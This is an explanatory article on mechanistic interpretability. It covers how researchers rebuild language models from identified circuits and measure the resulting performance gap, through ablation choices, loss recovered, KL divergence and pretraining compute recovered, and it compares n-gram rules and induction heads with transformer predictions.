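# Rebuilding language-model behaviour from interpretable circuits and measuring what is missing

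## What it means to rebuild a model from understood parts

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by describing what each of its internal parts computes and how the parts affect each other. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. For a language model, the "source code" would be a list of parts and what each one does.

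A direct way to test an explanation of a language model is to remove every part it doesn't cover and run the rest. If people understood the model, its performance would drop only a little. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the complete version of this as the field's greatest ambition: rewriting a whole network in a form people can follow, with no loss in performance. Nobody has done that for a large language model. Researchers have instead built partial models, which run using only the parts somebody claims to have identified, with everything else removed or frozen. The original network is called the full model, and the performance gap is how much worse the partial model performs.

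The gap is useful because plausible explanations are easy to come up with. An explanation of a neuron can fit every example a researcher looked at and still leave out most of what the neuron does. A model that runs on that explanation alone will make worse predictions, and how much worse they are gives some idea of how much the explanation left out.

### Next-token prediction and the transformer

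A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 1% gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero. The usual measure of a language model is its average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. Pythia 160M, the small open model that Paulo and Belrose worked on, had an average loss of 3.19 nats on their test prompts, about the same as if it had always split its probability evenly among 24 tokens, one of them correct.

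Most language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream at that position. The layers that follow come in pairs, an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the streams at some positions into the stream at another. The MLP layer passes the vector at each position separately through many simple units called neurons and adds the result back to the stream. A final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits become probabilities.

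Attention heads and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and every output so far. This makes a transformer easier to take apart, because a researcher can replace one term of the sum and leave the rest of the model running. Any component can also influence any later one, however many layers lie between them, so even a small model has many possible connections.

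A transformer with no layers is a good extreme case. As Elhage and colleagues point out, it cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". People can understand this model completely, but it models English very poorly.

### Circuits and superposition

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. The term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which traced how simple line and curve detectors in an image-recognition network combine into more elaborate ones. In language models, researchers usually define a circuit in relation to a specific task.

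Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use a standard example in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on this sentence but replace the activations (internal values) along every connection outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which Mary does the giving. If the output is still "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task on its own. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, and such circuits often contain under 5% of a model's connections.

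Finding a small circuit is easier than understanding one, partly because many neurons respond to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and describe one in their image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

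The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can give each concept, or feature, one of these. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in several others, an effect called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones on overlapping directions, because rare features are seldom active together and the network's nonlinear step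 can filter out faint interference. The paper notes that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition makes partial models harder to build. Keeping a neuron for one of its functions also keeps the others, and deleting it damages unrelated behaviours. It is now less clear how serious this problem is in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active units out of many. Raw neurons may therefore be a better starting point than people had assumed. But a sparse circuit can still be hard to read, because even if only ten neurons account for a prediction, each might have several other meanings.

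### Taking a component out

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest loss.

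The choice of replacement value can change the measured gap several times over. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. It deletes information that later components need, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also pass misleading information to those components, either by making one input look like another or by producing a combination of signals that never arose in training. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they ablated heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the disturbance that the replacement value caused. Zero ablation was also the harsher method in *Extracting Interpretable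 Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where the model reduced this way needed more components to keep its performance.

Mean and resample ablation are gentler, but they remove only what varies across the chosen texts and leave in place what is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). This lets a researcher isolate one task and ignore generic grammar. But if every text in the collection ends just before a name, the averages still encode that a name comes next, and the partial model gets that information from components nobody has explained. Averages over all of a model's training text contain less of this information, so the essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* treats them as a slightly stricter test.

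### What goes into a partial model

Some partial models keep the network's original components. Others use substitutes trained to imitate those components, and a few use rules or descriptions that a person can state. A small gap between the partial model's behaviour and the full network's would prove very different things in these three cases.

Keeping original components is the weakest test, because a component works whether or not anyone understands what it does. A researcher could keep the entire network, measure a gap of zero and understand nothing. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. On prompts involving the article "an", the researchers kept ten neurons across six layers and removed all other MLP computation in those layers. The predictions hardly changed. The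 median KL divergence from the full model, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, was 0.053. When they instead removed only six of those ten neurons (the other four are "always on"), it was 4.99. This is good evidence of where the behaviour is located but much weaker evidence of how the neurons produce it, and the attention heads and the remaining layers were all still running.

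A component's place in a circuit also doesn't show that it is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then measured accuracy on each task after ablating its own circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other five tasks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's; with a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models apparently need for nearly everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that few neurons belonged to the task as a whole.

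The most common trained substitute is the transcoder, a wider layer that researchers train to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will then have one meaning. A model that runs on such substitutes is called a replacement model. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder with 32,768 units, 32 of them active on any token, to replace one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The swap raised the loss to that of an earlier version of Pythia that had seen only 25% of the training data.

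Even a good substitute may have units that people can't interpret, because their behaviour was learned in training rather than written by a person. The original network may also work differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object that transcoders have a different functional form from the layers they replace, which makes it hard to relate an explanation of the substitute to the original network's weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes transcoder-based analyses that include an error term for whatever the substitute misses. This term makes the output match the full model's by construction, so researchers can see the gap only by leaving the term out.

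Written rules and descriptions make the strongest test, because anything their writer failed to notice is missing when the model runs. An early success came from image recognition. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how a network detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Its curve neurons responded much like those in the original network across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

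Rebuilding language models has been harder. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a one-sentence English description of each transcoder unit. Llama 3 Instruct 8B then predicted from the description and the surrounding text how strongly each unit should fire, and those predictions replaced the real activations. The loss rose to that of a Pythia checkpoint that had completed only 10–15% of its training, about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. The predictions had already been statistically corrected, and without that correction the results were far worse.

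The main problem was that predictors switched on units that should have been inactive. Only 32 of the 32,768 units should be active at once, so a predictor that correctly identified 99% of the inactive ones would still switch on more than 300 by mistake. In practice, predictors correctly identified around 80% of inactive units on average. A description like "words about law" may be true of a unit but still far too imprecise to run a model on.

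Llama, the model that interpreted the descriptions, was about fifty times the size of the model under study, and nobody understands it either. It may have caused some of the failure, and it would also have contributed to any success. Rules that a short program can execute avoid this problem, but it is hard to see how most of a language model's behaviour could be written that way.

### One task or all text

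The size of a gap also depends on what the partial model has to predict. On the John-and-Mary task, it is scored on choosing between two names in sentences that all have the same structure. A partial model can do well with nearly all of the network switched off, because the task requires so little of it. Predicting general text requires grammar, facts, punctuation, quotation, code and everything else the full model learned, and the researcher cannot pick the easy cases. A circuit that keeps 80% of performance on one task therefore does not show that anyone understands 80% of the model, or even 1%.

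A missing ability can also be hard to detect from the loss on general text, because that loss is an average over tokens. Suppose an ability matters on one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average rises by 0.003 nats, which would be easy to miss even if the ability were the one people most wanted to understand.

### Where the programme came from

The circuits work began with image networks at OpenAI in 2020, and it included hand-built reconstruction from the start. One of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues gave for believing in curve detectors was that they could set all the weights by hand and get similar behaviour. At the end of 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic applied the approach to language models. They studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and reported much less success with MLPs. The best-known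 circuit of 2022, for the John-and-Mary task, contained more than two dozen attention heads, but *an ambitious vision for interpretability* notes that the researchers who found it did not try to explain the MLP layers. The superposition paper of the same year offered a reason why those layers were so hard to interpret.

Researchers still disagree about whether full understanding is even a sensible goal. One reply to that essay argues that a large model learns more detail about the world than any person could keep in mind, and that even a reliable answer to a single question requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The essay's author concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the benefits justify trying. The author also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to measure progress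 with weaker ones.

Eight lines of work have produced such measurements. Researchers have approximated models with short word-sequence rules and induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), and have run circuits for single tasks and tested whether the circuits together account for the model's behaviour. They have written out a one-layer model as direct connections, replaced layers with trained substitutes that are easier to read, and trained models with almost all weights at zero. Others have split a whole network's weights into small pieces, worked with a model's own neurons and with written descriptions of them, or taken apart networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

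## How the gap to the full model is measured

Researchers report performance gaps in several ways, and the choice can make the same partial model look almost perfect or very poor. In a result from May 2026, for example, Braun and colleagues trained a small language model with 67 million parameters, split its weights into thousands of simple pieces, and then ran it using only the pieces that seemed to matter for each token. On text held out from training, the full model had an average loss of 2.71 nats and the partial model had 2.94. By one common measure, the partial model recovers 97% of what the full model learned, but by another it recovers only 11.8%.

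### Loss difference

The simplest measure is the rise in loss:

loss difference = L_partial − L_full

In the example, the difference in loss is 0.23 nats. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the partial model typically gives the correct token about 79% of the probability that the full model gives it (e^−0.23 ≈ 0.79). This measure needs no baseline, and *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) calls it a key way to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

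An increase in loss of a given number of nats matters more when the starting loss is low. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq argued that going from 1.5 nats to 2.0 is a lot worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. A language model gets below 4.5 nats early in training, mostly by learning common words and phrases, but getting from 2.0 down to 1.5 takes far more training. A partial model might therefore lack most of what the full model learned, yet have a loss only a fraction of a nat higher.

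Loss differences also depend on how much retraining the researchers allowed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) inserted a finished sparse autoencoder into a language model and then adapted the model around it, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap. The autoencoder's units were no easier to understand afterwards. The 2.94 for Goodfire's 67-million-parameter example is informative only because the team didn't train directly for a low loss with only the important pieces switched on. The company's technical appendix warns that such training could easily have produced an almost perfect score without capturing any more of the full model's computation.

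### Loss recovered

Many papers turn the loss difference into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_base − L_partial) / (L_base − L_full)

L_base is the loss of some very poor model. A partial model as bad as this baseline scores 0%, and one as good as the full model scores 100%. Goodfire's model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so a baseline that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.82 nats. The partial model then scores

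(10.82 − 2.94) / (10.82 − 2.71) = 7.88 / 8.11 ≈ 97%

A better baseline would lower the score. The same partial model would recover 90% of the loss against a baseline with a loss of 5 nats, but only 71% against one with a loss of 3.5 nats.

Papers on sparse autoencoders have often used an even worse baseline than uniform guessing. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured loss recovered against zero ablation. Setting the residual stream to zero partway through a model deletes everything the model has computed so far, and the remaining layers may then make confident but wrong predictions. One commenter in Bushnaq's thread suggested plausible losses of 13 nats after zero ablation, 3 with the autoencoder inserted and 2 for the full model. With those figures, the autoencoder would recover about 91% of the loss, even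 though a rise from 2 nats to 3 means the model is much less capable.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, raised this problem in the online discussion of the 2024 paper. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, even though GPT-2 obviously explains very little of what GPT-4 can do. Conmy replied that the team had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and also because it was a little easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires saying which texts the mean comes from. The revised paper included the raw losses so that readers could rescale them. That seems the right solution, since readers can use the raw losses to calculate the percentage for any baseline, which they can't do from the original percentage alone.

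### Comparing the predictions themselves

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just for the one that came next:

KL = Σ p_full × ln(p_full / p_partial)

The KL divergence is a sum over all possible next tokens, which researchers average over many positions in a text. Suppose the full model gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 20% and "fish" 10%, while the partial model gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 10% and "fish" 20%. If the next word is "cat", the loss difference is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.07 nats.

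The loss difference and KL divergence both average ln(p_full / p_partial), but the loss difference averages over the tokens that actually occurred, while KL divergence weights each possible token by the full model's probability for it. If the full model's probabilities matched real text perfectly, the two measures would agree given enough text. But a partial model that happens to avoid one of the full model's mistakes will have a lower loss and a higher KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the better choice if the aim is to explain the full model, including its mistakes.

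KL divergence may be too strict, though, because some of the difference it measures is probably noise that no explanation needs to reproduce. It also has the same problem of scale as the loss difference. According to one reply in Bushnaq's thread, destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a lot, while the remaining 5% of GPT-4's circuits might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Equal KL divergences in a weak and a strong model could therefore correspond to very different amounts of missing circuitry.

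Top-1 agreement is cruder. It is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first:

top-1 agreement = (positions with the same top token) / (all positions)

The share of tokens on which the two models have the same top prediction is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident each model is. If the full model splits its probability 51% to 49% between two words and the partial model does the reverse, they count as disagreeing, although their KL divergence is under 0.001 nats. If the full model gives a word 99% and the partial model gives it 40%, still its top prediction, they count as agreeing, but the KL divergence is at least 0.85 nats. A high score may also reflect the many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase.

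### Faithfulness on a single task

For circuits that perform one task, researchers usually replace the loss with a score for that task. A common definition of faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered:

faithfulness = (M_partial − M_base) / (M_full − M_base)

A circuit's faithfulness is (M_circuit − M_base) / (M_full − M_base), where M is the average score over a set of prompts and M_base is the score with every component ablated. On the John-and-Mary task, the score is often the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2.4 and the ablated model 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%.

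This score depends on only two tokens. A circuit could put "Mary" the right distance above "John" while ranking both below "the", and its faithfulness would still be 100%. Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged over prompts. If the full model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 1 and 5, the circuit gets 100% without matching the full model on either. Scores can even exceed 100%. Some components in the full model may reduce the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, and a circuit that leaves them out will do better on the task than the full model. Because the circuit is meant to match the full model, a score of 120% is an error of 20 points.

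### Pretraining compute recovered

In the discussion of zero ablation, Gao suggested measuring how much less compute it would take to train a model as good as the partial one. Two months later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original stream. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, so a researcher who saw only that score would have thought the reconstruction was nearly complete.

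Braun and colleagues use a version that is easier to calculate when the full model's training history is available:

pretraining compute recovered = the fraction *f* of training at which L_full(*f*) = L_partial

L_full(*f*) is the full model's loss after a fraction *f* of its training. In the example, the full model reached a loss of 2.94 nats after 11.8% of its training, or about 11,800 of its 100,000 steps.

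Bushnaq, who later co-wrote the Goodfire paper, made the general case for this kind of measure. Bushnaq argued that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model's residual stream usually reduces its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That is the loss from one autoencoder, and studying circuits means inserting them at several layers at once. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field didn't realise how large this loss was, because nearly all papers gave their results on a linear scale. The only evidence for the general claim was one published figure, the 10% for GPT-4, and a guess that most other autoencoders fell between 1% and 10%. Bushnaq had found most papers' results hard to convert to this measure.

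Gao agreed, calling loss recovered against zero ablation misleadingly generous. He also wanted a second measure alongside compute: whether people can state simple conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a given unit to fire. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on gated autoencoders, accepted that the problem was real and easy to overlook, but said the right scaling curve (the relation between a model's loss and its training compute) is usually hard to find. Nanda preferred to report the change in loss, and thought autoencoders could be useful even if inserting them greatly reduced the model's effective compute.

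Conmy had earlier objected that the compute measure takes a lot of compute because it requires information about smaller models as well as the autoencoder. Conmy also objected that results for one part of a network don't apply to others, because replacing an attention layer's output does little damage, replacing an MLP layer's output does more, and replacing the residual stream does the most. Gao answered that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one, that many model families already include them, and that every measure based on reconstruction shares the second problem. Conmy then withdrew the second objection.

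The difficulty of fitting curves matters less to researchers who have a model's training records or checkpoints. Goodfire trained its own model and could look up the answer in its training records, and the developers of Pythia published checkpoints from throughout training. For an outside researcher who has neither, Nanda's objection still seems right.

### Why the same model scores 97% and 11.8%

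The two figures differ because most of the fall in a language model's loss, measured in nats, happens very early in training. Goodfire reports several other losses matched to points in the full model's training, and together they give a rough learning curve. For each point, the table adds the loss recovered relative to uniform guessing and the learning rate, calculated from the published schedule.

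| Training completed | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Learning rate, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 3.02 | 96.2% | 99% |
| 11.8% | 2.94 | 97.2% | 97% |
| 26.9% | 2.84 | 98.4% | 85% |
| 82.4% | 2.72 | 99.9% | 17% |
| 100% | 2.71 | 100% | 10% |

An untrained model's guesses are close to uniform, so its loss starts at roughly 10.8 nats. The first 8% of training lowered the loss to 3.02 nats, which is 96% of the total improvement. The remaining 92% lowered it by another 0.31 nats.

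Early in training, a language model learns things that help it predict almost every token, while later learning is more specialised and barely lowers the average loss. Loss recovered weights every nat equally, so it mostly reflects the easy early learning, whereas pretraining compute recovered weights every training step equally.

Training steps may also be the wrong unit. The partial model is about three doublings of training behind the full one, since doubling 11.8% three times gives 94%. Measured in doublings, the gap looks large but much less severe than "88% missing" suggests. The percentage is also very sensitive to small changes in loss near 100%. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 lowers the score from 100% to 82.4%, while a rise from 2.94 to 2.95 lowers it only from 11.8% to 11.3%. For a very good partial model, an error of 0.01 nats in measuring the loss could therefore change the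 score by more than ten percentage points.

### Does the learning-rate schedule matter?

Another problem with comparing a partial model with mid-training checkpoints is that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may still be high at those checkpoints. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training because large steps keep overshooting good settings, while smaller ones let the weights settle. Goodfire raised its learning rate over 600 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. The rate was still at about 97% of its peak when the full model's loss matched the partial model's.

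That checkpoint was therefore an unfinished model. If Goodfire had planned a run of 11,800 steps and lowered the learning rate by the end of it, the loss would probably have been below 2.94. A finished model could then match the partial model with less than 11.8% of the compute, so the published score is probably too high. The size of the error is unclear. Going by the table, if finishing the run at the 8% mark lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, the score would fall from 11.8% to 8%.

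The learning-rate schedule can also change the score of the same partial model. Suppose two developers train identical networks to the same final loss, one lowering the learning rate gradually and the other keeping it high until the last tenth of training. The second network's loss will probably stay higher for longer and then drop quickly. A partial model slightly worse than the finished networks might match the first at 60% of training and the second at 90%. The schedule can affect Paulo and Belrose's comparisons with Pythia checkpoints in the same way.

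A fairer comparison would use several shorter training runs, each with its own complete schedule, but that takes more compute. It is also unclear whether those runs should use a network of the same size. Bushnaq's estimates assumed the best combination of model size and data for each amount of compute. When compute is limited, that usually means a smaller network, which would reach a given loss with less compute than a half-trained large one. Bushnaq also suggested keeping the data fixed and asking how many parameters a model would need to match the partial one.

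These differences make it risky to compare percentages from different papers. Braun and colleagues note that their method compares favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced weights throughout their model and the GPT-4 result involved only one layer. But GPT-4 had learned much more that an imperfect substitute could lose, so the two percentages can't show which method is better. Bushnaq's prediction that no autoencoder had recovered even half of a model's performance excluded models so small that they had barely any performance to lose.

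### Choosing a scale of precision

None of these measures determines how small a gap researchers should demand. Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *Dmitry’s Koan* argues that people always interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision", and illustrates this with two extremes. At one extreme, counts of word sequences up to three or four tokens long account for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. But these counts predict text worse than GPT-1 did, so nobody would say they explain Llama. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to include all the noise left over from training, which nobody wants.

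It is hard to find a principled point at which to stop explaining a network's behaviour. One option is to explain everything that lowers the training loss, but a network can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers that loss slightly. Measuring loss on new text excludes pure memorisation but still leaves some circuits that matter little. Vaintrob's example is a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen websites repeat. Because the quotation may appear in both the training text and the test text, a circuit that memorises it technically generalises, but that circuit hardly deserves as much attention as the network's concept of Paris.

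Vaintrob proposes making the precision explicit. A researcher would take a series of progressively worse versions of the full model, find the one whose loss matches the precision of the explanation, and run the interpretability experiment on that version. Training checkpoints could serve as this series, but Vaintrob doubts they are the best choice, because models often pick up less general behaviours before they learn to generalise. The alternative is to add controlled noise to the finished model's weights, so that the model first loses whatever takes a lot of information to store and lowers the loss very little.

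This doubt also applies to pretraining compute recovered. A score of 11.8% means the partial model's average loss matches that of an early checkpoint, but the two could be bad at different things. The partial model might keep an ability the full model learned late and lack one it learned early. Vaintrob also notes that many transformers can lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their top predictions, so part of a loss gap may have little to do with missing knowledge. Commenters in Bushnaq's thread suggested comparing scores on knowledge tests by subject, or talking to the damaged model to find out how it is worse.

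Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a much more demanding target. By his standard, very ambitious success would mean being able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of the "bits of optimisation" that training applied to it, with the unexplained 10% no more important per bit than the rest. Picking parts at random is meant to prevent researchers from explaining only the easy ones. Greenblatt roughly equates explaining 90% of the bits with being able to build a model as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. He expects this to require recovering well over 99% of the loss.

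Goodfire's learning curve supports that expectation. At 82.4% of training, the full model's loss was already within about 0.01 nats of its final value, so it had recovered 99.9% of the loss relative to uniform guessing. A partial model would need an even smaller gap to meet Greenblatt's standard on that model, but the actual gap is 0.23 nats. Greenblatt estimates that the work on curve detectors in image networks explained about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of the bits.

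The weak step is converting bits to compute. If late training steps refine a network less than early ones, 90% of the compute isn't 90% of the optimisation, and the learning-rate schedule also affects this figure. The standard is still useful because it rules out counting an easy early gain as near-complete understanding. It also allows for a very long explanation. Greenblatt estimates that an account of a trillion-parameter model would be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, or at least 100 million words (200,000 pages). None of the gap formulas penalises that length, though surprise accounting, which researchers have tried on very small networks, adds the length of the explanation to the surprise that remains.

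## Word-sequence rules and induction heads

The simplest partial model of a language model predicts the next token from counts of how often each short sequence of tokens occurs in the training text, without a neural network. A sequence of two tokens is called a bigram, a sequence of three a trigram, and a sequence of any length an n-gram. Anyone can read and check the resulting prediction rules. Elhage and colleagues showed that the smallest transformers work in much the same way.

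### One short text in three small models

The text "Mr Dursley slept. Mrs Durs" should continue with "ley". A common tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model has to predict "ley" when the current token is "urs".

A model with no layers, which can only learn bigrams, would probably give "ley" a low probability after "urs", because "urs" appears in many words. The earlier "Dursley" would make no difference.

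One attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. In a model without MLP layers, and leaving aside word order, the scores for the next token after a current token B are

scores = bigram(B) + Σ attention(B, A) × effect(A)

The sum runs over every attention head and every token A in the text so far. Attention(B, A) is the weight a head gives to A when the current token is B, and effect(A) lists how much A then raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The result is a set of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In the example, a head could give weight to the earlier "ley" when the current token is "urs", making another "ley" more likely. It will do this only if "ley" often followed "urs" in training, so the same method would not work for an invented surname. Most heads in the one-layer models that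 Elhage and colleagues studied do some copying of this kind, including about 10 of the 12 in one model.

Skip-trigrams also produce a characteristic error. Because effect(A) doesn't depend on B, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, but left open how much the errors add to the model's loss.

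They were cautious about calling even this model fully understood. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the effect table for one head has roughly 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database. They understood the algorithm, but nobody could remember all the contents.

With two attention layers, a model can form an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. In the example, this takes three steps:

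1. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer copies in information about the token before it, "urs". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", a head in the second layer searches for a position whose previous token was "urs", and finds the first "ley".
3. That second head copies "ley" into the prediction.

This works for any surname, because the model doesn't need to have learned which fragments go together. Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Most of the other heads in the two-layer model didn't combine significantly, so they acted as more skip-trigrams.

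### How much of a transformer do n-gram rules capture?

Larger models still contain something like a bigram table. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models of up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights that would make bigram predictions when nearly all other weights are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a real bigram model.

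Finding such a subset is fairly weak evidence, because the search optimises for bigram predictions and can also find good subsets in networks with random weights, particularly if they have trained embeddings. Stronger evidence is that removing the subset from a trained model badly damaged its predictions. Chang and Bergen suggest using these subnetworks as a base and adding other circuits to see what each contributes.

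Longer rules get closer to the full model. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built 378 distinct rules from up to seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, ignores others, and treats others as wildcards. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed that exact phrase in the training text, while another looks up what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". Nguyen compared the rules with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories (simple children's stories written by GPT-4) and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia.

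For each token in held-out text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction.

| Comparison | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Closest of all 378 rules, against the transformer | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Closest rule that uses only an unbroken sequence up to the current token, against the transformer | 65.6% | 52.8% |
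| One fixed rule, against the transformer | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The transformer, against the actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

With another way of measuring closeness, the best figures rose to 79% and 68%. But these figures depend on choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Nguyen says this describes the predictions without explaining them, since the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. Only the fixed rule could be run as a partial model. It uses the longest recent sequence that also occurs in the training text, and its agreement with the transformer is about 21 percentage points lower on both datasets.

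With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will also agree with the transformer by luck. Nguyen partly addressed this by comparing the full probability distributions. On TinyStories, even the closest rule put an average of 27% of its probability on different tokens from the transformer, and on Wikipedia it put 39%.

The rules do worst where the transformer's predictions vary between training runs. Nguyen trained five copies of the TinyStories model on the same stories in different orders. One of the rules usually fitted well where the copies agreed, even if the context was rare in training, but no single rule could fit all five where they disagreed. Nguyen suggests treating the disagreements as noise. That may be right for many of them, but some could involve an ability that only certain copies had learned.

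Other misses occur because no rule can use a token more than seven places back or learn from the text it is predicting. If a story introduces an invented surname, an induction head can copy it, but a rule can't predict from counts in the training text that the name is likely to come up again. Nguyen also points out that a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics calls for much more than matching tokens. In some cases, though, the rule differs from the transformer and is right. In one held-out story about a girl who loved to climb, the closest rule correctly predicted "climb" after "She", while the transformer predicted "would".

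Top-1 agreement also barely reflects what a larger model learns beyond a smaller one. Nguyen trained models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters for the same number of passes through each dataset. The larger model's loss was 0.21 nats lower on TinyStories and 0.37 nats lower on Wikipedia, but its agreement with the rules was only slightly higher, at 78.2% versus 77.9% on TinyStories and 65.0% versus 63.8% on Wikipedia.

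A more recent approach does not need a transformer to choose its rules. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) introduced tree-grams, which merge the vectors of neighbouring tokens one or two at a time, level by level, until they produce a prediction. On TinyStories, tree-grams did about as well as the best transformers for sequences of up to about eight tokens, counting the one to be predicted. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts. Das and colleagues say this could simply be because they haven't yet found the best way to train tree-grams.

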